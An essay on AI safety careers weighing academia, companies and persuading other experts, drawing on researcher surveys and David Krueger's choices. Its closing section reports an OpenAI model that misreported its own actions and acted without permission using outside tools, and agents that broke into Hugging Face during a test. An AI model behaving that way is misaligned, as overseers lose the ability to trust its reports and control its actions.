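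Company rules can also discourage publishing. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that people avoided projects they might not get permission to publish. At nonprofits the obstacle is more often habit. In 2023 Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Anyone who might want a university job later should probably write a few conference papers anyway. Doctoral students can drop out fairly easily if they get a good offer from a safety organisation.

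Moves between safety organisations look much simpler, at least for senior people. LawZero's short profile *Geoffrey Irving* lists a Stanford doctorate, film work at Pixar and Weta Digital, and posts at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Irving left DeepMind for the UK institute in December 2023 and started there the following April. At the time he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power.

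He now calls that "a bad take". Some research does go most smoothly inside a company, but he had underestimated how much independent groups could do. In 2026 he announced that he would return to the Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research, while continuing to advise the institute. Coefficient now funds that nonprofit, Resolution. Irving has therefore worked for companies, a government and a nonprofit without any visible penalty for switching. But none of these moves was to a professorship, and few people have the record to follow the same route.

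## Why might persuading experts in other fields matter more than one's own research?

A professor can usually train more people than a researcher at an AI company, and academics are more likely to listen to a fellow academic than to an outsider. David Krueger chose Cambridge over industry partly for these reasons. He thought most people could easily do more good through others than through their own research. The argument is plausible, but it's easy to overestimate the benefit, because some students would have worked on the problem anyway and others will do work of little use for safety.

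### From one career to a whole discipline

Even a productive researcher publishes only a few papers a year, and few papers matter much. A discipline has thousands of members who already have salaries, grants and students, and they take advice on what to study mainly from people they regard as colleagues. An insider who persuades a small part of the discipline to work on superintelligence risk might therefore achieve more than they would through a lifetime of their own research.

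Leech's lower figure for the number of academics working on AI is 84,000. If one in a thousand of them switched to a relevant problem, that would be 84 people. Even after his 80% discount, they would be equivalent to about 17 full-time safety researchers.

The estimate's weak point is the assumption that a single advocate can persuade one researcher in a thousand. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and those who are persuaded will usually have heard the case from several other people too. If ten advocates share the credit equally, each has added 1.7 researchers. That is still better than working alone, but it leaves little to offset the years it takes to become an insider.

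An academic can influence a discipline through its students, its research topics or its public judgement, and these work quite differently.

Training students adds new people, whom a supervisor can at least count, but the effects of lecturing are much harder to trace. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls taking Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks in 2012, when he was more or less giving up on becoming a professional musician. Krueger later became an AI safety professor, which Hinton could hardly have predicted when he taught the course.

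Persuading colleagues to change topics is faster because they are already trained. But good arguments may not be why they switch. Transformer cites a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why some language-processing researchers took up mechanistic interpretability: students needed advisers, and funders needed people to give grants to. A professor with safety funding and keen students might therefore draw in more colleagues than one with better arguments, though those colleagues may leave when the funding ends.

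A field's public judgement can change without anyone changing their research. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in AI, human extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared that raising it would harm their careers. In 2023 he initiated a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed it.

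The signatures don't show that anyone changed their mind, because people sign what they already believe. But the signatures did let worried researchers see how many others were worried, which Krueger had called extremely valuable a year earlier. They may also have influenced people outside the field, since a Pew survey cited by Transformer found that most American adults trust scientists to act in the public interest.

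### Krueger's case for Cambridge

In *AI x-risk reduction* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Krueger (2021) explained why he had accepted a tenure-track job at Cambridge. He was comparing it with research jobs at AI companies, so we can infer little about nonprofits from his argument. He granted that companies offer more resources and fewer duties besides research, that a company would probably build AGI first, and that its employees could influence how. He called these good reasons to join a company, "but far from definitive".

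His first argument for academia was mentorship. His quick estimate was that an academic can produce about 10 new researchers in five years, compared with about 3 in industry, and he expected this to lead to much faster exponential growth.

Ten doctoral students in five years is close to the most that one professor can train. Cambridge limits a professor to eight at a time, so if each takes four years, a full group produces two graduates a year. The exponential growth is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose Krueger trains ten people in each of two five-year periods. If all of the first ten become professors and train ten each in the second period, the total is 120. More realistically, only one becomes a professor, and the total is 30. If a company researcher trains three people in each period, and the first three each train three more, the total is 15.

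Krueger also thought academia suited him. He didn't much like coding and wasn't a theorist. He described himself as an extrovert with far more ideas than he could pursue alone. He said he wanted to spend his time managing people, writing and giving talks, and disliked the idea of having a boss.

His remaining argument was that a university is a better "bully pulpit", a position from which to speak out. A tenure-track post at a top-20 university has higher status than a company research job, and many academics regard employees of big technology companies as somewhat suspect. Companies don't support many forms of outspoken advocacy, and he thought them unlikely to back rules that threatened their core business. He believed radical governance measures and political activism alongside the companies' critics would probably both be necessary. Tenure protects that kind of advocacy much better than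 a company contract does.

Krueger thought the choice depended on when AGI would arrive, on personal fit, and on whether a person expects their impact to come mainly from research they conduct or lead, or from their influence on students, other researchers and important decision-makers. He thought influence could easily be the larger source for most people. He made an exception for someone with a clear research agenda, an account of how it would substantially reduce the risk, and well-examined grounds for believing it would go much worse without them.

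Krueger didn't think the exception applied to him, because all the technical research he could imagine doing seemed fairly marginal. The Future of Life Institute's profile, *David Krueger*, gives a more general reason, that technical research may be important but is unlikely to be decisive. The argument depends heavily on this claim, since someone who thinks a new alignment method might decide the outcome has much less reason to prefer persuasion.

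Krueger offered little evidence. He first wrote that his arguments had generally proved stronger than those for industry, then corrected this to say that people tended to think better of academia after talking to him. He said he wasn't very confident even of that.

### What the commenters said

The most detailed reply came from someone who had already discussed the question with him. This commenter expected good research to grow the field more than direct mentoring would, because research opens up new problems for others to work on and students can already get mentoring from ordinary doctoral programmes.

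Good research can also influence other experts, which makes the choice between research and influence less stark. *David Krueger*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, lists a 2022 conference paper on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained model stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Krueger wrote it with four other people. The paper gave his co-authors experience and presented a safety problem to mainstream machine learning researchers.

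The same commenter thought that early research matters more than later research, which favours working wherever one can do good work fastest, and for the commenter that was industry. A company salary would also allow much larger donations, though Krueger said he had basically not considered salary. The commenter wasn't convinced that radical governance measures would be necessary, but still found the bully pulpit the most persuasive argument for academia.

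Another participant pointed out that academia is harder to enter, since tenure-track jobs at top-20 universities are very hard to get. Krueger already had his offer. Someone who tries and fails can still become a company researcher, after perhaps two years of postdoctoral work. Krueger said he had been prepared to go anywhere in the world, and would definitely have reconsidered academia only if he couldn't get into the top 100 universities.

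Fields such as language processing posed a harder problem, because many people thought nearly all the high-impact work there came from companies with large models. A commenter suggested that a safety-minded professor in such a field might achieve little directly, with all the benefit coming from graduates who joined those companies. Krueger replied that academics could work with companies or push for large government funding, and that he was more optimistic than most about research on toy problems.

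One commenter doubted that the number of people would matter much, and expected rapid progress to come from software that speeds up AI research. This was speculative in 2021, but frontier AI companies have since increasingly used AI to automate their own research, as the Common Dreams opinion piece *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes. If AI also takes over much of the safety research, ten extra junior researchers are worth less than Krueger's estimate implies. His argument about advocacy avoids this problem, because governments and companies would still have to decide what to build.

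### Ten students or three?

The reply that students could find training elsewhere is easiest to assess with numbers. Krueger counted everyone a supervisor trains. What matters is how many of them would not otherwise have joined, and how relevant their work is afterwards. An estimate of the useful researchers added in five years is therefore

people trained × share who would not otherwise have joined × relevance of their work

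where a relevance of 1 means work aimed fully at the problem. Only the numbers of people trained below come from Krueger. The other inputs are invented for illustration.

- **University:** 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0
- **Company:** 3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.08

The university trains more than three times as many people but no longer has an advantage. The table shows that small changes can restore it.

| Change to the inputs | University | Company |
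|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| University share rises to 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.08 |
| University relevance rises to 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.08 |
| Both of these changes | 3.60 | 1.08 |
| University trains 7 people, not 10 | 0.70 | 1.08 |

The university share of 0.2 reflects the worry that keen students would enter the field anyway. But when far more people apply than supervisors can take, an extra place still adds someone, so Saphra's remark to Transformer that "Academia is not hurting for students" does not by itself support a low figure. If Krueger accepts a student who also had an offer from another safety group, that group can take the next person on its list. That person, or someone further down the queue, gets a place they would otherwise not have had, though they may be weaker than Krueger's student.

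The replacement effect matters for supervisors too. Without Krueger, the places for safety students at Cambridge might not have existed, whereas a company's second-choice hire would probably have trained safety researchers as well. This suggests that the university share should be at least as high as the company's. With equal shares, the university stays ahead if the relevance of its graduates' work is above 0.27.

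Relevance is therefore the input to worry about, because it will be low if students choose topics mainly for being easy to publish, or if graduates leave for unrelated jobs. A supervisor can at least influence the topics by choosing students who care about the problem and steering them towards useful projects.

Researcher-years also allow a rough comparison with doing research oneself. Five years of fully relevant work contributes five researcher-years. An additional researcher contributes ten by working on the problem for ten years, but only two if superintelligence arrives two years after they start. The supervisor will usually also have done some research in the meantime.

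### From Cambridge to Evitable

Krueger trained students at Cambridge. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview from that time, describes his group of seven doctoral students, whom he encouraged to drive their own research. He already doubted that alignment could ever be good enough to make superintelligence safe. He thought people would sometimes have to agree not to build or release a system, which would require many supporters in academia and the wider world beyond the "die hard people" who were already convinced.

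In 2023 Krueger also became a research director at the new UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he left in early 2024 after six months. He has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS". He moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, where he had been a student, and became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025.

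That November he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform and organise the public and to end the race to build superintelligence. In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger (2025) argued that governments could stop the race by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and that the barriers to this are political rather than technical. According to its fundraising page, Evitable planned to begin 2026 with media appearances and message testing, then build coalitions with other groups, and finally try to make AI a prominent issue in the US midterm elections.

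Krueger is on leave from his university for 2026 and isn't taking new students, so for now he has given up the part of his 2021 case that included numbers. This is consistent with his more recent statement to the Canadian committee that interpretability, testing and alignment were all technically inadequate. If he is right, a student's work on any of them has almost no relevance, whether the student trains at a university or a company.

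The university posts still seem to have helped him as an advocate. Evitable lists its founder's credentials among the things that set it apart from similar groups, and a donor commenting on the page was impressed that he had trained under Bengio and written with Hinton. His career is therefore better evidence that a university is a good place to gain standing than that it is the place to use it. It is also only one career, and few professors would want to run a public campaign.

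### How persuasion can backfire

An advocate can make a field less sympathetic to safety work. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of drawing 50 researchers into safety work and a 40% chance of putting off 50 who would otherwise have joined on their own. The expected gain is 10 researchers, though it would appear to be 30 if we ignored the possible losses.

Evitable acknowledges that its own campaign could polarise the debate along party lines or damage the reputation of the wider AI safety community. It plans to check facts carefully, avoid exaggerated and politically coded language, and test its messages on different groups. These precautions are sensible, but they can't remove the risk.

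Safety researchers have already lost some respect by making overconfident claims. Transformer reports Krueger's view that unsupported claims on LessWrong led some established academics to conclude that its users were confident and ignorant. Language-processing researchers have also complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream venues and so rediscover existing methods. An advocate who wants colleagues to take up a safety problem should probably read their papers first.

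Talk of extinction can put people off even when the speaker is careful. *The role of academia in AI Safety* warns that a focus on existential risk can leave listeners feeling "Pascal mugged", meaning pressured into action by a huge but very unlikely loss. The writer felt this on first hearing the argument. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects on political grounds that such narratives draw attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. This is awkward for Krueger's strategy because people who hold that view are often the critics of big technology companies he hoped to have as allies.

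Public confrontation is riskier still. The psychologist Steven Pinker declined to debate the blogger Scott Alexander because he thought in-person debates were confrontational. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander agreed that such debates were bad for finding the truth, but called Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable and said he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm. He also answered Pinker's arguments, and may have convinced some onlookers. There is no evidence that the letter hardened anyone's views, but a psychologist who shared Pinker's doubts would have little reason to feel welcome.

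Recruits can also make AI more powerful instead of safer. No study measures how often this happens, so this argument rests on reasoning. Someone who comes to believe that superintelligence is possible may decide to help build it, and a graduate with safety training has many of the skills that an AI company's other teams want. Common Dreams notes that academics now run workshops on recursive self-improvement at leading conferences, when a few years ago the topic would have got them laughed at. The topic's new respectability helps people who want to build self-improving AI as well as people who want to prevent it.

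In the example above, 10 × 0.2 means that the university brings in two people who would not otherwise have joined. Suppose each recruit, at the university or the company, has a one-in-four chance of ending up in capabilities work, and would do as much harm there as a safety researcher whose work is fully relevant does good. The university's total then falls from 1.0 to 0.25, and the company's from 1.08 to 0.51. This probably overstates the harm, since a company that can't hire one capable engineer will usually hire another. The danger is smallest when the person persuaded already works on capabilities, because switching to safety takes effort away from that work. It is greater with a mathematician or neuroscientist who had no plans to work on AI.

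## Can experts in other fields be persuaded, and do they then change their work?

Many AI researchers say a single conversation about AI risk had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but hardly anyone has checked whether it changed their research. Opinion across the field has shifted since 2022, and rapid progress in AI probably explains more of the shift than arguments do. Nearly all the evidence concerns machine learning researchers, and much of it comes from people who were trying to persuade them.

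### Ninety-seven conversations before ChatGPT

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences the year before, and the other five on recommendation. Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

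Five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 replied. Gates (2022) reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 42 of the 82 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take a new action at work. If everyone who didn't answer was unaffected, the shares fall to 43% and 12% of all 97. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the follow-up, so it can't explain these answers.

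The answers are hard to interpret, though. The researchers were reporting to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. Gates asked whether their beliefs had changed but not in which direction, so someone who became less worried could also have said yes. Gates also didn't define a new action, so it might have been a new project or a chat with a colleague.

Gates also asked 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, and 13 (24% of those who answered) were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 could be as low as 13%. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. The others mostly had different priorities, wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, or thought they were too far from the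 relevant research to be a good fit.

None of the 13 people who expressed interest in alignment research during the interview were among the 12 who later took a new action. This may be chance, since one would expect an overlap of only about two people. But it suggests that an advocate shouldn't put much weight on a polite expression of interest.

A better sign was whether people said they had changed their mind about something during the conversation. Of the 58 who answered, 24 said they had, and they were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49). Gates found little else that predicted who would be affected. Sympathy for the arguments was more common at higher-ranked universities, but this may be due to chance, because Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests. If it holds, it is encouraging for anyone hoping to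 persuade influential academics.

### Arkose's 311 calls

Arkose, the nonprofit that closed for lack of funding, held similar conversations on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff had one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and only 4% of participants had more than one. Staff explained the catastrophic risks, discussed safety research close to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs, funding or training. They could also introduce people to 41 advisers who worked on safety.

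Arkose reports that 78% of professionals said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. However, only 52% of participants (about 162 people) gave feedback straight after the call, so the 78% represents about 126 people. Counting everyone who didn't respond as a no lowers the share to 41%. The true figure is probably between the two, because people who found the call useless had less reason to fill in a form. Respondents also answered before they'd had time to do anything, so many must have been predicting what they would do.

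Arkose invited between 200 and 500 professionals a week to a call, and 2.3% responded overall. If an outsider emailed all 84,000 academics in Leech's lower estimate and got the same response rate, about 1,930 would reply. If one in a hundred of those later moved into safety research, 19 would move, compared with 84 in the earlier example in which one in a thousand switched. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, but it would have to be more than four times higher to reach 84. A colleague would presumably get more replies than a stranger, which supports Krueger's case for working from inside a discipline, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

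A commenter asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or publications. Arkose replied that privacy concerns made it hard to share specific successes. It did share a chart of participants' answers from six months after their calls, but these were again self-reports. It's therefore impossible to say how many of the 311 went on to do safety research, or how many of those would have done it anyway.

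Arkose applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and got little or no explanation for the rejections. It guessed that funders may have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. Arkose's closure is only weak evidence that its calls didn't work, since funders turn down good projects too.

### What researchers like to read

Advocates who can't arrange a conversation often send an article instead. Gates and a colleague showed introductory texts and talks on AI safety to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at the three main machine learning conferences of 2021. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. According to *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, they preferred technical material by machine learning researchers and disliked philosophical approaches,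 speculation and an emphasis on fear.

The experts most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley. They least liked essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, both then at Open Philanthropy, which people in effective altruism tend to like. This at least suggests that advocates are poor judges of what will appeal to outsiders.

Commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a reader could agree with every word and carry on as before. One noted that an article on a different subject might have been rated highest. Others thought the ratings partly reflected the authors' status, and one suggested testing this by swapping the names on the articles. The study could show which texts an advocate can send without annoying people, but not whether those texts change minds.

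Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing that. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings:

- a summary of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor
- a warning about other technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
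- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- an ordinary *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, as a control

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

This survey had a stronger design than Gates's, because it included a control text and measured opinions before and after the reading. It found a weaker effect, but only 87 people got past the reading stage, or roughly 22 per text, so it could have missed a moderate one. A few minutes of reading is also much less exposure to the arguments than an hour with someone who can answer objections. The two results are compatible if conversation persuades people better than text does, or if Gates's interviewees overstated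 the effect on them out of politeness.

### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

Field's main finding was that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

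The "tool" group also knew less about safety research. Only 21% of all the experts knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, teaching people the basic ideas should make them more concerned.

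The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and were far more worried than everyone else, so they may account for part of the correlation. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about a risk are more likely to read about it.

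Opinions in the survey weren't entirely consistent either. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both. Agreeing that researchers in general should be concerned doesn't commit a person to anything, so it isn't much of a guide to what they will work on.

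The sample also has some common weaknesses. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. People who were already interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

### How much did AI progress do?

The longest record of researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the newest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news site's account of the survey.

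| Survey | Respondents | Year of 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2022, while safety researchers were making their case in books, talks and papers, the forecast date moved by two years. It then moved by twelve years in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release and the shift are probably connected. But these are forecasts of AI progress, so we should expect progress to affect them more than arguments about danger do. Each round also used a new sample, so the table doesn't show that any individual changed their mind.

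The evidence on risk itself is less clear. The median respondent's estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. This could reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers to such questions. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about this bad was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% across three wordings in 2024.

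Only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited in 2024 responded. Portfolio notes that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and that these experts have no track record of predicting AGI. Wording also matters a great deal. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every task, the date was 2042, but when it asked about every occupation, the date was 2098. The risk estimates seem less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the question gave similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other.

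*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a newer set of interviews, gives some idea of how progress persuades people. It covers 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

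The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the academics were more likely to see major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the difference to first-hand experience. People inside the companies had watched the systems improve for years and had seen earlier arguments about what AI couldn't do fail. Academics who see only the released products get this evidence later and in a weaker form.

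Some participants offered less flattering explanations for the divide, pointing out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave academia for these companies, and that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. They relied on one person to code the themes and used Claude to sort participants' positions. The interviews included only seven company researchers, which is too few to measure how wide the divide is, though their answers can suggest why it exists.

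Progress in AI can also make people more open to argument. In Gates's interviews, people who didn't believe AGI would ever arrive hardly ever reported changing their minds. Gates concluded that expecting AGI is roughly a precondition for worrying about it. A more capable model can therefore overcome the objection that AGI will never arrive when no essay could, which gives arguments about alignment a chance to persuade. An advocate who couldn't persuade a colleague in 2021 might reasonably try again now. In October 2026, 30.4% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

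### Concern without a change of work

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. A different team surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019, and a strong majority already said safety research should have a higher priority, but safety papers were very rare at the main conferences that year. Since opinion was favourable years before the research appeared, the later growth in safety papers must have needed something else, such as money, capable models to study, or supervisors willing to take on the subject.

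A person can also believe in a risk without ranking it highly. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because someone might give a 10% chance of disaster over the long run and still worry more about deepfakes this year. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

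Worried researchers also disagree about what to do. Asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the present pace. Two years later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of another group of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Different samples and questions could explain the gap, though the incidents of 2026 may well have changed some minds.

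Researchers may have career reasons to keep their concern out of their work. An academic told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher recalled an academic setting where people felt they couldn't discuss such ideas for fear of losing funding. Company staff, by contrast, said their leaders encouraged these conversations. An advocate who convinces a junior academic in private may therefore see no change in that person's work until someone senior makes the topic safe to discuss or a funder pays for it.

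Gates concluded that advocates should bring researchers concrete technical problems close to their existing work. Few researchers can abandon their field, but many could add one project. This seems right, and insiders are well placed to do it because they know which problems a colleague could take on with existing students and equipment. But the project closest to a researcher's existing work may also be the least relevant to superintelligence.

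### Outside machine learning

Philosophy offers one documented case of experts taking up the subject. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the extinction statement Krueger initiated, paid a group of philosophers to spend several months on conceptual questions about AI risk. One of the fellows, Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, had previously worked on subjects such as the philosophy of language. He then began publishing on AI safety. He wrote with Jacqueline Harding about how to define it and co-edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on it.

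But argument may have had little to do with it. The philosophers applied for the fellowship, so they were presumably interested already, and it gave them time, money and company. Measuring the programme's effect would require comparing the fellows with similar applicants who were turned down. The programme does show that a discipline with no laboratories can change direction quickly, because a philosopher can switch topics without buying equipment or retraining a research group.

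The evidence from other disciplines is mostly about opinions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel judged that 18 of 24 types of risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

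A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and the second is a much lower bar than extinction. When the experts named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, just ahead of the concentration of power. People outside machine learning can evidently take AI risk seriously without thinking mainly about superintelligence. Cyberattacks or concentrated power may be a better place to start than superintelligence when recruiting a security researcher or a political scientist.

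Economists and policy researchers also sit on an expert panel that gives regular forecasts about AI, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Taking part keeps them thinking about advanced AI, but they can answer a monthly questionnaire without changing their own research.

Advocates also cannot assume that the next generation of experts already agrees with them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the wording of the extinction statement. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The polls differed in timing and context, so the gap may not be real, but the results don't support the idea that highly educated people are easier to convince.

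### When a discipline turns hostile

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy found that the obvious ways to grow a young field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and professorships, often work. But his cases also included cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, whose supporters faced strong opposition from established scientists.

Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. In 1982 the professional society for cryobiologists, the scientists who know most about freezing living tissue, changed its rules so that it could refuse or expel anyone who practised or promoted cryonics. A cryobiologist who thought the idea deserved study then risked exclusion from the field's main society by pursuing it. The people best able to find and fix the technical problems with cryonics had good reason to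 stay away, so it lost potential critics as well as recruits.

In nanotechnology, the main loss was funding. Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, and warned of what might happen if they copied themselves without limit. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, argued that such machines were impossible and accused Drexler of frightening children. The US government started a large nanotechnology programme in 2000. Drexler had helped to make the word "nanotechnology" famous, but most of the money went to other researchers for work on materials, chemistry and electronics at very small scales.

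Neither case proves that hostility held the field back. The critics may have been right about the science, and a field built on a mistaken idea ought to have trouble recruiting. Two cases are also too few to show how often an early quarrel does permanent damage.

The resemblance to AI safety is still uncomfortable, because AI safety also began outside universities with dramatic claims about a technology that didn't exist yet. Within machine learning the danger has mostly passed, now that some of the field's most respected members have endorsed the concern and its main conferences accept hundreds of safety papers a year. Economists, psychologists and lawyers are at an earlier stage, and many have not met a colleague who works on superintelligence. Their first impression may depend on whether the first one they meet knows their discipline well enough to avoid needless disputes.

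## Who has more influence over AI companies and governments?

A company's own staff can delay or stop a model before anyone outside knows it exists. They have the least power when caution would mean losing the company's lead, which is probably when their influence matters most. Outside evaluators and professors can't stop a release, but they can tell governments and the public things a company would rather keep quiet. They can do this only if they can discover those things and don't depend on the company for money or access.

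### Safety tests inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when this could be unsafe.

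OpenAI gave up a more useful product when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that a model also has to avoid "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Astra had improved on this. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new models.

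It is less clear that safety staff prevailed over the company's commercial interests. A model that misreports its own actions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. In July hundreds of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and the Australian government and the United Nations later discovered similar, smaller intrusions. The same decision without that pressure would be stronger evidence of the safety team's influence.

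OpenAI treated the earlier GPT-6 Astra differently, although that model was dangerous in a more obvious way. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. It expanded testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A follow-up, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also paused much of its model development for two weeks, as Reuters journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported.

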